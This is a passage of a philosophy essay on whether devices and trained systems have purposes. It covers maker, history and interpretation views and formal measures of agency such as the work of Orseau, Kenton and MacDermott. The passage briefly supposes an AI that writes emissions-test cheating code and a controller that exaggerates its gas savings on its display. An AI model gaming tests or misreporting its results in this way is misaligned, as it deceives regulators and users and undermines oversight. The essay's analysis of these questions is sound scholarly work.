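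They call the combination triadic agency. A user delegates a goal, a designer creates an artefact to achieve it, and the artefact helps bring about the result. The user here is whoever commissions the artefact, in this case the managers rather than the drivers. The fraud needed the user, the designer and the software, but the software contributed no intention.

A change to the story supports them. Suppose the same code had got into the cars by mistake, perhaps left over from laboratory trials. The engines would have behaved in exactly the same way, but the misleading test results would have been a fault instead of a deception, only because nobody intended them.

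Johnson and Verdicchio also imagine that the managers replace the engineers with an AI that designs software, and ask it to make the car pass the test at no extra cost. The AI writes the same kind of cheating code. They hold that the AI still has only causal agency, and they look for responsibility among the managers and the people who built the AI, who may have been careless about illegal solutions. That may settle who is responsible for the harm, but it doesn't identify anyone who had the purpose of deceiving. The managers may have wanted only to pass the test, and no engineer thought of deceiving anyone. Johnson and Verdicchio can consistently say that nobody had that purpose, even though running the code counts as cheating under the agency's rules. But they admit that they have no decisive evidence that a computational system can't have intentions, so their denial that the AI has any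 is partly an assumption.

### Dennett's two-bitser

Daniel Dennett argues against the maker view with an example that its defenders, such as Searle, could accept. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), he discusses the coin tester from the drinks machine that went from the United States to Panama, which he calls a "two-bitser" because "two bits" is American slang for a quarter. He asks when its acceptance state starts to mean that a Panamanian coin is present. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise holder chose the machine because it can detect those coins, the first acceptance counts as a correct detection. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing until someone notices that it is useful.

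Dennett then describes a much more capable artefact, a giant robot carrying someone who hibernates until 2401 to see the 25th century. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and perhaps form alliances with other robots that carry sleepers. It makes its own plans for four centuries, and some of them may go against the sleeper's interests. People who believe in original intentionality still have to say that its purposes are only derived, because someone built it to protect the sleeper.

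But Richard Dawkins describes living things, humans included, as survival machines that natural selection built to carry genes into the future. If the robot's purposes are derived because its design serves something else, then by the same reasoning so are ours. Genes have no minds, so tracing our purposes back to them does not lead to anything that has meaning by itself. Dennett accepts this result. He also accepts that a thought may have no single correct reading. Suppose someone moves a man called Jones to a planet where "schmorses" look just like horses, and Jones sees one. Dennett's opponents insist that there must be a fact about whether Jones is thinking of a horse, a schmorse or neither. Dennett replies that if two readings are equally well supported, no further fact makes one of them right, and he says the same about the two-bitser.

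One answer from defenders of original intentionality is that derived intentionality, by definition, comes from minds that use or interpret a thing, and natural selection has no mind. Dennett acknowledges this problem and asks how the literal could depend on the metaphorical. He replies that selection can favour a design for one reason and not another without representing the reason. For instance, it favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because of their rhythm. The history view tries to establish that this kind of history can fix a function, and with it a meaning.

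A defender can also distinguish where a capacity came from and what it does now. Searle compares intentionality to photosynthesis, which is also a biological product that depends on particular causes. Natural selection explains why plants have leaves, but the leaf makes the sugar. Natural selection could likewise explain why people have brains without being the reason their thoughts are about anything. Others appeal to self-knowledge. The philosopher Saul Kripke, discussing a puzzle of Wittgenstein's, calls it bizarre to suppose that he has no direct access to what he means by "plus".

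The first two answers seem to show that human thoughts are not derived in the way the note to the husband is. They don't explain how brains can have such thoughts, which Searle mostly leaves to biology. The dispute matters less for the window sensor than one might expect, because Dennett and Searle agree that what its message means depends on what people use it for. They disagree about whether that makes its meaning different in kind from a thought's.

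### When nobody planned the result

The maker view has its hardest case where devices from different companies interact and produce something that no maker or user had in mind.

The view works well in some cases. Suppose a lighting program from another company finds a pattern in the household's data and begins to turn on the hall light whenever the window message arrives, since someone is usually at home then. Nobody wrote this rule. Then the wind blows the window open while the house is empty, and the light comes on. The household can still call this a mistake, because people want hall lights on when somebody is there. As with Popa's toy robot, general human purposes are enough to make it an error, even without a specific plan.

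In a second, harder case, the household adds a cooling unit from another maker, with a factory setting of 17 °C, while the heating controller stays at 20 °C. A wireless thermometer sends its readings to both. Every ten minutes each device corrects a quarter of its own error, and the boiler's ordinary output again covers the heat that leaks through the walls. The room settles at 18.5 °C, where the heating adds 0.375 °C each interval and the cooling removes the same amount. If a draught lowers the room to 17.5 °C, it returns to 18 °C, then 18.25 °C, and so on towards 18.5 °C. Together the two devices show plasticity and persistence, but nobody chose the temperature they keep.

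A defender of the maker view can call 18.5 °C a by-product of two devices working against each other. If the household notices the temperature, likes it and changes nothing, 18.5 °C becomes one of their purposes, much as the franchise holder gave the two-bitser a new function. Johnson and Verdicchio trace the chain back to a person. Here that would probably be whoever installed the cooling unit without checking the heating, who may have been careless but did not want a temperature of 18.5 °C.

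So the defender has to say that the room keeps returning to a temperature that nothing in the house has the purpose of maintaining. This is consistent, because goal-directed behaviour differs from assigned purpose, but it limits what the view can explain. People's purposes explain why both machines are there and why they are set to 20 and 17 °C. Explaining why the room returns to 18.5 °C after a draught also requires describing the two feedback loops and how they interact.

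## The view that selection or learning gives a device its purposes

Hearts are for pumping blood, although nobody planned them. On the history view, then, the lack of a plan doesn't settle whether the two rival machines have the purpose of keeping the room at 18.5 °C. That depends on why the machines are there. The household installed one because it heats and the other because it cools. It didn't install either because the pair holds the room at 18.5 °C, so that temperature is a by-product after all.

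### Wright's formula

The American philosopher Larry Wright reduced this idea to two clauses in the 1970s. The function of X is Z if both X is there because it does Z and Z is a result of X's being there. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith, who quotes the 1976 version, is struck most by its simplicity, since philosophers in the 1960s were used to definitions at least six lines long.

For a heart, the formula picks out pumping. The thumping noise also results from the heart's being there, so it meets the second clause, but it fails the first because it isn't why animals have hearts. The formula also resolves Garson's puzzle about the kidney, because the filtering done by earlier kidneys explains why this one grew.

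A thermostat is on the wall because it keeps the room at a chosen temperature, and a person who knew that thermostats do this bought one. Wright held that a thing can be there because of its effects through either conscious choice or natural selection, so his formula covers the maker view's cases as well as the heart.

The window rule, a line of code in the controller's program, satisfies both clauses. It is there because it stops the boiler when a window is open. If the line also adds an entry to a log that nobody reads, that is only a side effect. Suppose a programmer accidentally leaves in another line, which stops the controller from installing updates, and the next update would have deleted that line. The line blocks updates and is still there because it does, so by the formula blocking updates is its function, though most people would call it a bug. Wright's critics raised cases of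 this kind, in which a fault lasts because of its own effects.

### Functions that come from copying

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan bases functions on copying. In a passage quoted by the philosopher Buller, she says that an item has a function when its presence depends on "reproduction from ancestors having similar traits" and those traits were part of the cause. The update-blocking bug has no ancestors, so on her account it has no function. If a computer virus contained the same line, passed down through thousands of copies because it kept updates from deleting them, the line's function would be to block updates, even if it first got in by accident. Millikan's account seems to give the right result in both cases.

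Buller also quotes a definition by the philosopher Karen Neander, which ties functions to an organism's genes and the fitness of its ancestors. Devices have no genes, so they cannot have functions in Neander's sense, though they could under Millikan's wording.

An item can have a function it is unable to perform, because the function comes from its ancestors. A sensor that left the factory with a broken switch has never signalled anything, but it belongs to a line of sensors that did, so it is defective and not merely inert. Taken literally, Wright's formula has trouble with this case, since it explains an item's presence by what that item does, and this sensor has never signalled.

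Millikan calls a function "direct" if an item has it because the item is a copy in such a line. A "derived" proper function comes from the function of whatever produced the item. Her best-known example is a chameleon on a background that no chameleon has sat on before. The pattern on its skin is new, not copied from an earlier one. But the mechanism that produced it has the function of matching the skin to whatever is underneath, so this pattern is for matching this background. Millikan (2021), in *A Bet With Peacocke*, remarks that many people are surprised that individual items "quite new under the sun", including the products of learning, can have functions defined by evolutionary history.

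A mass-produced window sensor can have both derived and direct functions. The first prototype had only a derived function, which came from its designers' intentions. The ten-thousandth unit also has a direct function if the factory kept making sensors because the earlier ones reported open windows and customers bought more. The two functions can differ. Suppose the designers wanted to save gas, but the model sells because insurers give a discount to homes that get a warning about windows left open at night. The later units then have the derived function of saving gas and the direct function of helping to keep out burglars, which perhaps nobody at the factory intended. A radio message sent this morning is new, like the chameleon's pattern, and gets its function in the same way, from a sensor whose job is to send signals that match the state of the window.

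So a device can have a function that its designers never intended. That function isn't yet the device's own purpose, because the sensors keep being made only as long as customers want something from them.

### Dretske on wiring and recruitment

The American philosopher Fred Dretske wanted to know when an internal state controls a movement *because of* what the state indicates. His answer, mainly in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), depends on a distinction between two kinds of cause. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, illustrates it with a computer mouse. Moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and the programming are the structuring causes, which explain why moving the mouse moves the cursor rather than doing something else. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, uses the thermostat in his house, which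 turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68 °F. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, but it starts the heater and not the washing machine because somebody connected the thermostat to the heater.

Dretske treats a piece of behaviour as a whole process in which an internal state C causes a movement M. For him, asking why an animal moved means asking why its C causes M, and the answer is a structuring cause. A complete account of the nerve impulses that triggered the movement would answer a different question, so it would not rule out explaining the movement by the animal's reasons.

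He then explains how C can come to represent something. C *indicates* a condition F if, given fixed background conditions, the probability of F when C occurs is 1. Since representation can be mistaken and indication can't, C must do more than indicate F to represent it. C acquires the function of indicating F when something recruits it to cause M because it indicates F. From then on C can occur without F, and when it does, it misrepresents.

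The philosopher Stich explains this with a rat in a Skinner box, a cage in which pressing a bar releases food, in this case only while a light is on. One of the rat's perceptual states indicates that the light is on, but before training that state has no link to bar pressing. Conditioning creates the link because pressing brings food when the state occurs, and pressing brings food then only because the state indicates the light. Dretske counts the state as a belief, or at least a rudimentary one. He identifies the matching desire with the rat's tendency to form such links when the movement brings food.

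The metal strip in an old thermostat also indicates something, since it bends as the room cools. It controls the boiler because it bends this way, but only because an engineer knew that it did and wanted a switch that would close in the cold. If she had wrongly believed that some other strip bent in the cold, she would have installed that one. Dretske concludes that the strip controls the boiler because of her reasons, not because of anything in its own history. He is almost as strict about inborn reflexes, since only learning in the individual meets his standard. Natural selection explains why there are moths that dodge bats, but in his view it doesn't explain why a state in a particular moth causes it to dodge, because the moth's genes had already built that link.

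### When training does the wiring

Suppose the heating controller arrives without a window rule. When it receives the window message, it has a 50% chance of shutting off the boiler. The controller loses points for wasted gas and cold rooms, and after each cold morning the program moves the probability a fifth of the way towards the choice that would have scored better. When the window is open, shutting off the boiler scores better, so the probability of doing so rises to 60% after one morning, 68% after two and about 95% after ten. If the sensor had been on a kitchen cupboard, shutting off the boiler would only have made the house cold, and the probability would have fallen to about 5% after ten mornings.

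No engineer connected this message to this command. The link developed because the message indicated an open window on those ten mornings, when the magnet was still in place. This looks like recruitment in Dretske's sense. If the glue fails in the spring, the controller will be acting on a false alarm, judged by what the message indicated when the link developed.

The first of Ludwig's two relevant objections is that beliefs don't have fixed effects. A man who believes that a colleague has insulted him may do nothing, return the insult or plot the colleague's downfall, depending on what else he believes and wants. If a state got its content by being recruited to cause one movement, that content can't explain why the state later causes a different one. This is a serious problem for Dretske's account of people, but less of one for the controller, in which one message drives one command. Dretske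 meant his theory for believers, but it may fit simple learning machines better.

The other objection is that a state acquires its function only by coming to control the movement, so the function can't be the reason it controls the movement. The earlier indicating is the reason. Someone could reply that citing the function is a way of referring to that earlier indicating, but Ludwig asks why we wouldn't then cite the indicating directly. I think much of this is compatible with the history view, because the ten mornings still explain why the message stops the boiler, and the link still has a job it can fail at. Defenders of the view only have to give up the claim that having this job makes the boiler stop.

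### Whose purpose counts in a trained network

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) apply ideas of this kind to neural networks, programs made of many simple units whose connections change in strength during training. In their invented example, a program called SmartCredit gives a loan applicant named Lucie a credit score of 550. The bank can show her a diagram of the network, with its ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections, but this doesn't explain why the number is about her credit. The training does more to explain it, because the program repeatedly adjusted its connections to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. With other data, the same starting network could have learned to sort people by their politics or their favourite films.

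Cappelen and Dever bring in functions to explain how SmartCredit could say of Lucie that she is high risk, and not merely mention her and the property side by side. They suggest that an internal state does this if its role is to give rise to judgements that guide action. What counts is the role that design or evolution gave the state, even if it sometimes performs badly. That leaves open whose purposes fix the role, and they list three options:

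- The role comes from what the designers intended, perhaps in some complicated way.
- It comes from whatever promotes the system's own survival, or the nearest equivalent of survival for a program.
- It comes from the goal of the humans and the AI together, as one system.

For the learning controller, these options can give different answers. Its designers want it to save gas. Its survival might mean staying on the wall and having its program copied into new units, and a controller that exaggerates its savings on the display might do better at that than one that reports them accurately. The household and the controller together might have the goal of a warm house at a price the family can pay. Only the second option, survival, could easily give the controller a purpose of its own, but it also most needs an account of what survival means for a program.

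Cappelen and Dever propose to pick whichever kind of purpose would give interpreters the most knowledge. This is a sensible rule for people who want to understand a program's output, but it gives up one attraction of the history view, which is that a thing's past determines its purpose whether or not anyone finds the answer useful.

### Accidental duplicates and deliberate copies

In 1987 Davidson imagined Swampman, a creature that comes into existence by chance and matches a living person molecule for molecule. Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on the history view his heart pumps blood but does not have the purpose of pumping it, and his thoughts are about nothing, a result Cappelen and Dever call arguably bad. In Ludwig's plainer case, you become convinced that someone, perhaps yourself, has existed for exactly five minutes. You would still explain what that person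 did by their reasons, but Ludwig argues that Dretske's account rules this out.

One reply is that such cases test the wrong thing. In her paper on proper functions, Millikan wants to know what functions are, whereas other writers analyse what people mean by phrases such as "in order to". A chemist likewise wants to know what water is, and an imaginary liquid that only looks like water is no evidence against the chemist's account. Another reply is that Swampman soon acquires a history. Once a burnt finger has changed how he reaches for a stove, he has a learned link like the rat's. This reply shortens the time he spends without functions, but Ludwig's five-minute-old man may not have learned anything yet.

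The Swampman objection is much weaker for devices. If lightning in a scrapyard fused some parts into a perfect window sensor, few people would insist that it had a purpose before someone fixed it to a window. Swampman is troubling because it seems obvious that he thinks, but it doesn't seem obvious that the sensor has a purpose.

An exact copy of a trained model differs from an accidental duplicate because it is made deliberately. Suppose the manufacturer copies the learned 95% from the test house into a million new controllers because it worked there. On Millikan's account, the copied link has a direct function, since it descends from one that did something useful. Dretske's standard seems to exclude it, because none of the new controllers went through the ten mornings, and the company installed the link for its own reasons, as the engineer installed the strip. The copies would still fail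 this standard if they were treated as one program with one history. Cappelen and Dever distinguish a program, as an abstract mathematical structure outside space and time, from the physical machines that run it, and an abstract structure can't have learned anything. Millikan's treatment suits software better, because so much software consists of copies, and Dretske's would give a purpose to the controller in the test house but not to a million others that behave in the same way.

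An engineer could also type 95% into a controller without any training. Its circuits would be identical to those of the trained controller, but only the trained one would have a learned function. History theorists can accept this, since a forged banknote may be physically identical to a genuine one. But because both controllers will behave identically, their histories explain how the link got there without helping to predict what it will do.

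### A score that people chose

The controller changed over the ten mornings only because someone had decided that wasted gas should count against it. Popa says that artificial life forms still serve the project of the people who set them up, and she would presumably say the same of the controller.

This can't be the whole answer, because an experimenter decided which movement would bring the rat food, and the link still seems to be the rat's own. The same holds for selection. Peacocks' tails grew long because peahens preferred long tails, but nobody concludes that the tail's purpose belongs to the peahens. Someone's choices can therefore shape a trait without the trait's purpose being theirs. However, the rat needed food before it met the experimenter, and the tail brought the peacock offspring, whereas a low gas score doesn't benefit the controller. By Dretske's definition, the controller's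 tendency to form links that lower the score might even count as a desire, which suggests that the definition is too broad.

Cappelen and Dever describe a loan program in which the human choice becomes more remote. At first, the programmers score it on how often it wrongly predicts whether a borrower will default. Later they score it on the money its mistakes cost the bank. Suppose the first version misses ten defaults of £20,000 each and the second misses fifteen of £4,000 each. The second makes more mistakes about defaults, but the losses fall from £200,000 to £60,000. If the new training has turned the program from a detector of defaults into a detector of costly defaults, it isn't doing its job worse. Finally, the programmers score it only on the bank's overall financial health. It does very well, but nobody can now say what it looks for in an application.

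One could answer that the program looks for loans that improve the bank's health. Cappelen and Dever reply with a human adviser who gets the same instruction and works out a successful method. If he said that he looked for loans that improve the bank's health, his employers would think he was holding something back. Their goal explains why he has his rule, but the rule itself is different. Cappelen and Dever add that a program might revise its own scoring, so the programmers would need a further score to judge the revisions, and perhaps another to judge changes to that one. People would still set the highest score, but it would determine less and less of what the program does.

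Suppose the household stops caring about gas. If it also switches the controller's score to comfort alone, ten more cold mornings with the window open will lower the probability of a shut-off from 95% to about 10%, and the old function will fade as the household's wish did. If the controller has stopped learning, the link stays, and on the history view the link is still for saving heat, although nobody wants the heat saved. Whether this makes saving heat the controller's own purpose depends on whether such a purpose must be independent of other people's wants from the start or only has to outlast them.

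## The view that a system has purposes if that description predicts it best

On the interpretation view, whether a system has purposes depends on how well we can predict it by treating it as something that pursues goals, whatever its past. The trained controller and the one with the typed-in 95% behave identically, so they have the same purposes or neither has any.

### Three stances

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) introduces the view with the example of a player trying to predict a chess computer's next move. The player could take the physical stance and work out from the laws of nature what the current will do in every part of the machine. This would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, the player would follow the steps of the program and assume that each part does its job. From the intentional stance, the player would assume that the computer has certain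 information about the board and wants to win, then work out the most rational move and expect the computer to make it.

Each shortcut adds a risk. A design-stance prediction fails if a part breaks, and only the physical stance can predict the breakdown. An intentional prediction fails in that case too, and also if poor design keeps the program from choosing the best move. Dennett thought the risk worth taking because the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. The same person can change stances, for example by playing against the computer in the morning and repairing it in the afternoon.

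In the example house, the electrician who traces voltages takes the physical stance. Someone using the design stance needs only the rule that the boiler stops when the window message arrives. Someone using the intentional stance would say the controller believes a window is open and wants to save heat, but this description predicts the device's behaviour less well than the rule does. If the sensor's battery is flat and an open window cools the room from 20 °C to 12 °C in a few minutes, an agent that wanted to save heat would suspect the window and stop the boiler. The controller has no rule for this case, so it turns the boiler up.

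In 1971 Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He thought doubts about whether a chess computer *really* has beliefs were misplaced, since its opponent will expect the same move whether she speaks of its beliefs or its stored information. Someone could accept this as a method of prediction and still think that chess computers have no desires.

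### What a thermostat believes

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, considers a simple thermostat in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). It turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too hot, and otherwise leaves it alone. McCarthy ascribes three possible beliefs to it (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. He doesn't ascribe to it any beliefs about the weather, or even about whether the heat is on. He also doesn't require it to understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" is part of our language and not the thermostat's.

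McCarthy considers it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. He thinks ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate but of little use, since anyone can understand a thermostat without doing so, and he admits that he insists on it partly to provoke.

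Describing devices as having beliefs and purposes had some use in McCarthy's own house, where the devices sent one another messages. Thermostats upstairs and downstairs told a central system when to send hot water to each area, and another thermostat told the furnace when to heat the water. When it became too hot upstairs, McCarthy asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken. A controller had tried to shut off the flow, but the valve was stuck. The plumber therefore went to the valve, though he would have gone to a sensor if one of the thermostats had held a false belief.

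McCarthy also gives criteria for ascribing beliefs to a machine. The beliefs should be few and reasonably consistent, change sensibly with what the machine observes, and, together with its goals, explain what it does. If the machine communicates, the beliefs we ascribe to it should include what it asserts, unless we also ascribe to it a goal that involves lying. By these criteria, a window sensor whose magnet has dropped off has a false belief, and a stone has no beliefs.

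The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a further requirement, the "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to different sights and smells, and a physiological account is unlikely to reveal anything that all these movements, and only these, have in common. Saying that the animal wants food identifies what they share. A thermostat does badly on this condition because the same mechanism closes its switch every time. McCarthy could reply that the same belief can be attributed to thermostats with very different mechanisms, from a bent metal strip to an electronic sensor. This is true, but the simple rule that a thermostat closes its switch below the set point also covers them all.

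### Useful or true

Navigators can find their position by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the earth, although there is no such sphere. If describing a controller as having goals is useful only in this way, the usefulness of the description doesn't show that the controller has goals.

In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views of belief. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact about which other people can only make educated guesses. On the second, it is like having style or talent, which is a matter of interpretation. Dennett wants to keep part of each view, holding that beliefs are objective but that people can discern them only by using the intentional stance, as the pseudonymous writer jbkjr (2021) explains in an online summary, *Grokking the Intentional Stance*.

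Dennett argued for their objectivity later, in *Real Patterns* (1991). The paper prints frames of 900 dots in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, except that some dots have the wrong colour. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only ten dots are wrong, the sender can transmit the rule and a list of exceptions instead. Ten bits are enough to identify each exception, so the list takes about 100 bits, and the whole message is much shorter than 900 bits if the rule is short. A random frame has no description shorter than the dot-by-dot list. Dennett concludes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than that list, whether or not anyone ever finds that description.

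Dennett applies this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its neighbours are on, turns on if exactly three are, and otherwise turns off. The rule has no exceptions, so the physical stance predicts the grid perfectly. But an arrangement of roughly ten trillion cells can work as a general-purpose computer, and so can play chess against itself. Someone who recognises this can predict the grid by working out White's best move, instead of updating trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. The prediction can fail, because the program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and break the machine. It is also less precise, since Dennett estimates that in chess the intentional stance usually eliminates only about 90% of the legal moves, which would leave three out of thirty. That is still much better than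 chance, and he contrasts it with astrology, where nobody has ever got rich by betting on the supposed patterns.

*Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that data scientists' practice complicates Dennett's step from compressed data to simple high-level models. One difficulty appears in his own example, where a receiver can rebuild every dot from the compressed frame, but nobody could rebuild ten trillion cells from the words "rook takes queen". Dennett allows for inexact copies that keep only the pattern people care about. This seems a fair answer, but then which data the pattern has to fit depends partly on people's interests.

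Dennett accepts a further limit on objectivity. He holds that nothing decides between equally good readings in the case of the horse and the schmorse, and he says the same of equally good readings that make different predictions. Two observers might both predict a woman called Ella well for years, even though they sometimes disagree about what she will do next and neither can improve his account by learning from his failures.

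In many other cases, one description of a system's goal predicts its behavior better than the alternatives. While the frost held the example room at 18 °C, the readings could not show whether the controller's goal was 18 °C or 20 °C. If the goal were 18 °C, the room should stay at that temperature when the frost ends, but it climbs to 20 °C. The interpretation view therefore has an answer to one of the puzzles facing the feedback view.

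### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses a calculation to choose between stances. It compares two descriptions of a system that receives inputs and returns outputs. The system can be described as a *device*, which follows a rule that links inputs to outputs, or as an *agent*, which chooses the outputs that best achieve some goal, apart from occasional errors. "Device" is a technical term here, and a thermostat might turn out to be an agent. The paper presents the device description as the physical stance and sets the design stance aside, though a rule that links inputs to outputs seems closer to the design stance than to physics.

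Each side is a mixture of many hypotheses. The device mixture contains all the rules under consideration, and the agent mixture contains all the goals and all possible rates of error. A mixture's score is the weighted average of the probabilities that its members give to the observed behaviour. If both mixtures start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent) = agent score / (agent score + device score)

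Suppose a system makes ten moves, each up, down, left or right, and every move is the single best one towards one particular goal out of four. An agent with error rate *e* makes ten best moves in a row with probability (1 − *e*)¹⁰, which averages 1/11 over all error rates from 0 to 1. That goal has a weight of 1/4, and the other three can only raise the score, so the agent mixture scores at least 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44.

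The device mixture's score depends on the contexts in which the system moved. A context is the system's last move together with whatever is in front of it. The first time a context occurs, each of the four moves has a probability of 1/4. After the system makes a move, the probability of the same move in that context rises to 2/5, then to 3/6 after a repeat, and so on. If all ten moves are the same and occur in a single context, the device mixture scores 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × … × 10/13 = 1/286, and the probability that the system is an agent is about 0.87. If five contexts occur twice each, and the system repeats its move in each, every context contributes 1/4 × 2/5 = 1/10. The device mixture then scores 0.00001, and the probability of an agent exceeds 0.999.

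The difference arises because one goal accounts for all ten moves, whereas a device would need a separate habit for each context. This nearly quantifies Bennett's unity condition.

Orseau and colleagues follow Dennett in placing the thermostat on the borderline, since "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature close to the set value" are about equally simple. The same formulas support this for a short run of readings. Suppose a controller switches the boiler on at each of five cold readings and off at each of five warm ones. The candidate goals are to keep the set temperature, to make the room as hot as possible and to burn as little gas as possible. The device mixture scores 1/6 for the cold readings and 1/6 for the warm ones, which multiply to 1/36. The agent mixture scores about 1/33, so the probability of an agent is about 0.52. After fifty readings of each kind, that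 probability rises to about 0.90, because the device mixture has two unknown error rates, one for cold readings and one for warm ones, while each goal has only one. Whether the thermostat is a borderline case therefore depends on how much of its behaviour one has seen and how one formulates the alternatives.

The paper tests the method in a simulated grid with walls, where a triangle moves among balloons of four colours and reaching each balloon is a candidate goal. Even a device that responds only to its last move and the cell in front of it could follow any of about 280 trillion fixed rules. The calculation classed as devices both a triangle that ran in circles and one that turned whenever it met a wall, though a spectator might have said the second wanted to avoid walls. It classed a triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon as an agent, at odds of more than 900 to 1.

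A triangle did not have to be efficient to count as an agent. One took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 were enough, but the odds that it was an agent were still nearly 100,000 to 1 because the balloon was so hard to reach. Another triangle changed its destination. The device description fitted it better than an agent description with a single fixed goal, but once the agent mixture allowed occasional changes of goal, the agent description fitted much better.

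The calculation gave a triangle that moved at random for 100 steps a 0.92 probability of being a device. This number means little, because both mixtures predicted the triangle's moves slightly worse than giving each direction a probability of 1/4 every time would have, so the calculation was comparing two poor descriptions. The tests are also easy in an important way, because the experimenters picked the four goals in advance. They show that the calculation matches ordinary judgement in simple cases, but not that it could find the goal of an unfamiliar machine.

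### Other formal measures

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, also want to allow for false beliefs. Their central object, the "teleo-environment", is an imagined environment that takes in the system's actions, returns sensor readings, and sometimes produces a success signal that the system cannot observe. An observer may ascribe a teleo-environment to a system if the system's behaviour would maximise the probability of at least one success there. The system then acts as if it believed it lived in that environment and wanted success, though its real environment can be quite different.

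Under this definition, the beliefs we ascribe to a system can depend on its goal. Suppose a window sensor has to get an alarm through at least once and never receives an acknowledgement. It first sends the alarm on channel 1, which works with probability 0.9. If channel 1 worked, it will work again, and if it failed, only channel 2 will work. The sensor should make its second attempt on channel 2, because repeating the alarm on channel 1 helps only if it has already got through. It should therefore act as if the first attempt failed, although the chance of that is only 10%. McGregor and colleagues prove that one can always update the ascribed beliefs this way, by assuming at each step that the system has not yet succeeded, as long as it has no limits on memory or similar resources.

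*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a causal definition of agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. To test for this, one changes what the actions do and sees whether the system's policy changes too. Suppose someone rebuilds the heating so that the "on" command cools the room. A controller with a fixed rule would keep sending "on" when the room is cold, so it fails the test. The learning controller would eventually change its policy, at least if its training continued. The result also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the system includes the engineer, even the fixed controller might pass, since she would have written the opposite rule for the rebuilt house.

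*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming a certain goal than by guessing at random. The prediction comes from the most random policy that achieves the goal to a given degree, so it assumes nothing about the system except the goal and how well the system achieves it. If there are four possible moves and one is best each time, a system that always makes the best move scores 2 bits per move, the maximum. One that makes it nine times out of ten, and otherwise picks at random among the other three, scores about 1.37 bits, and one that makes it a quarter of the time scores zero. A system that scores zero for one goal may still score high for another.

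### Priors and computing power

Critics object that such a verdict depends partly on the observer's assumptions. The calculation for the ten moves began with equal odds. An observer who thinks that only one system in a hundred is an agent would put the probability of an agent at about 0.06 instead of 0.87 with a single context, but still at about 0.96 with five. The starting odds matter less when more behaviour has been observed. The result also depends on the list of candidate goals. If there were 1,000 equally likely goals instead of four, and only one fitted the moves, the probability in the single-context case would fall from 0.87 to about 0.03.

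Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their probability subjective. Dennett has more trouble accepting it because he wants the patterns to be objective. *The intentional stance*, a Lancaster University teaching text, presents Dennett's own version of the problem, in which Martians are such good physicists that they can predict the stock market's closing figures from the motions of particles, without ever treating people as believers. If people have beliefs only because other people can't do the physics, then whether they have beliefs seems to depend on the observer's limits.

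Dennett replies that the Martians would miss what physically different events have in common. A broker can place the same order by telephone or on paper, and the effect on the market is the same even though the particles move very differently. The Martians could predict each case without noticing this similarity. The reply is good for brokers but much weaker for the window controller, because an observer who knows the controller's rule already knows what all its shut-offs have in common.

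Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raises a different problem in a comment on jbkjr's post. The intentional stance may predict a system's behavior in every situation seen so far, but this doesn't explain why it should keep doing so in new ones. "It wants to save heat" could predict the controller's behavior for years, until the sensor's battery runs out. jbkjr agrees that one needs further assumptions about how a system works inside. The test in *Discovering Agents* helps somewhat because it is based on what a system would do in a changed world, but someone still has to make the change or know the mechanism well enough to predict its effect.

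### Lookup tables

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and finds its replies by looking them up. A heating controller could work in a similar way. With 100 possible temperatures and a reading every ten minutes, a table based on the latest reading needs 100 lines, and one based on the last hour of readings needs a trillion. If someone filled in the right command on every line, the intentional stance would predict the controller's behaviour very well, even though the controller only looks up commands.

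The formal version doesn't exclude such a table. In their general scheme, Orseau and colleagues halve a device's weight for every extra bit in its description, so a trillion arbitrary-looking lines would have almost no weight and the agent description would come out as more probable. They welcome this kind of result, and give the example of the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves. It can play well even without searching ahead, and "it wants to win at the game of go" is a far simpler description than its long list of numerical parameters.

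Block's machine is a strong objection to the claim that good predictions prove intelligence or understanding. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that they prove goal-directed behaviour, because a controller that makes the right correction after every disturbance keeps the room at 20 °C, however it finds the correction. But the definition of an agent in *Discovering Agents* excludes a controller that looks up its corrections in a finished table, because the table would stay the same if its commands began to have different effects.

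### A goal for every behaviour

It is easy to invent a goal that fits what a system does. We could say, for example, that a falling stone has the goal of following exactly the curve that it follows. McGregor and colleagues prove a general result: for any deterministic behaviour, there is a teleo-environment in which that behaviour is the only optimal one. This can be an environment where any departure from what the system actually does makes success impossible. So being optimal for some goal cannot, by itself, distinguish agents from anything else.

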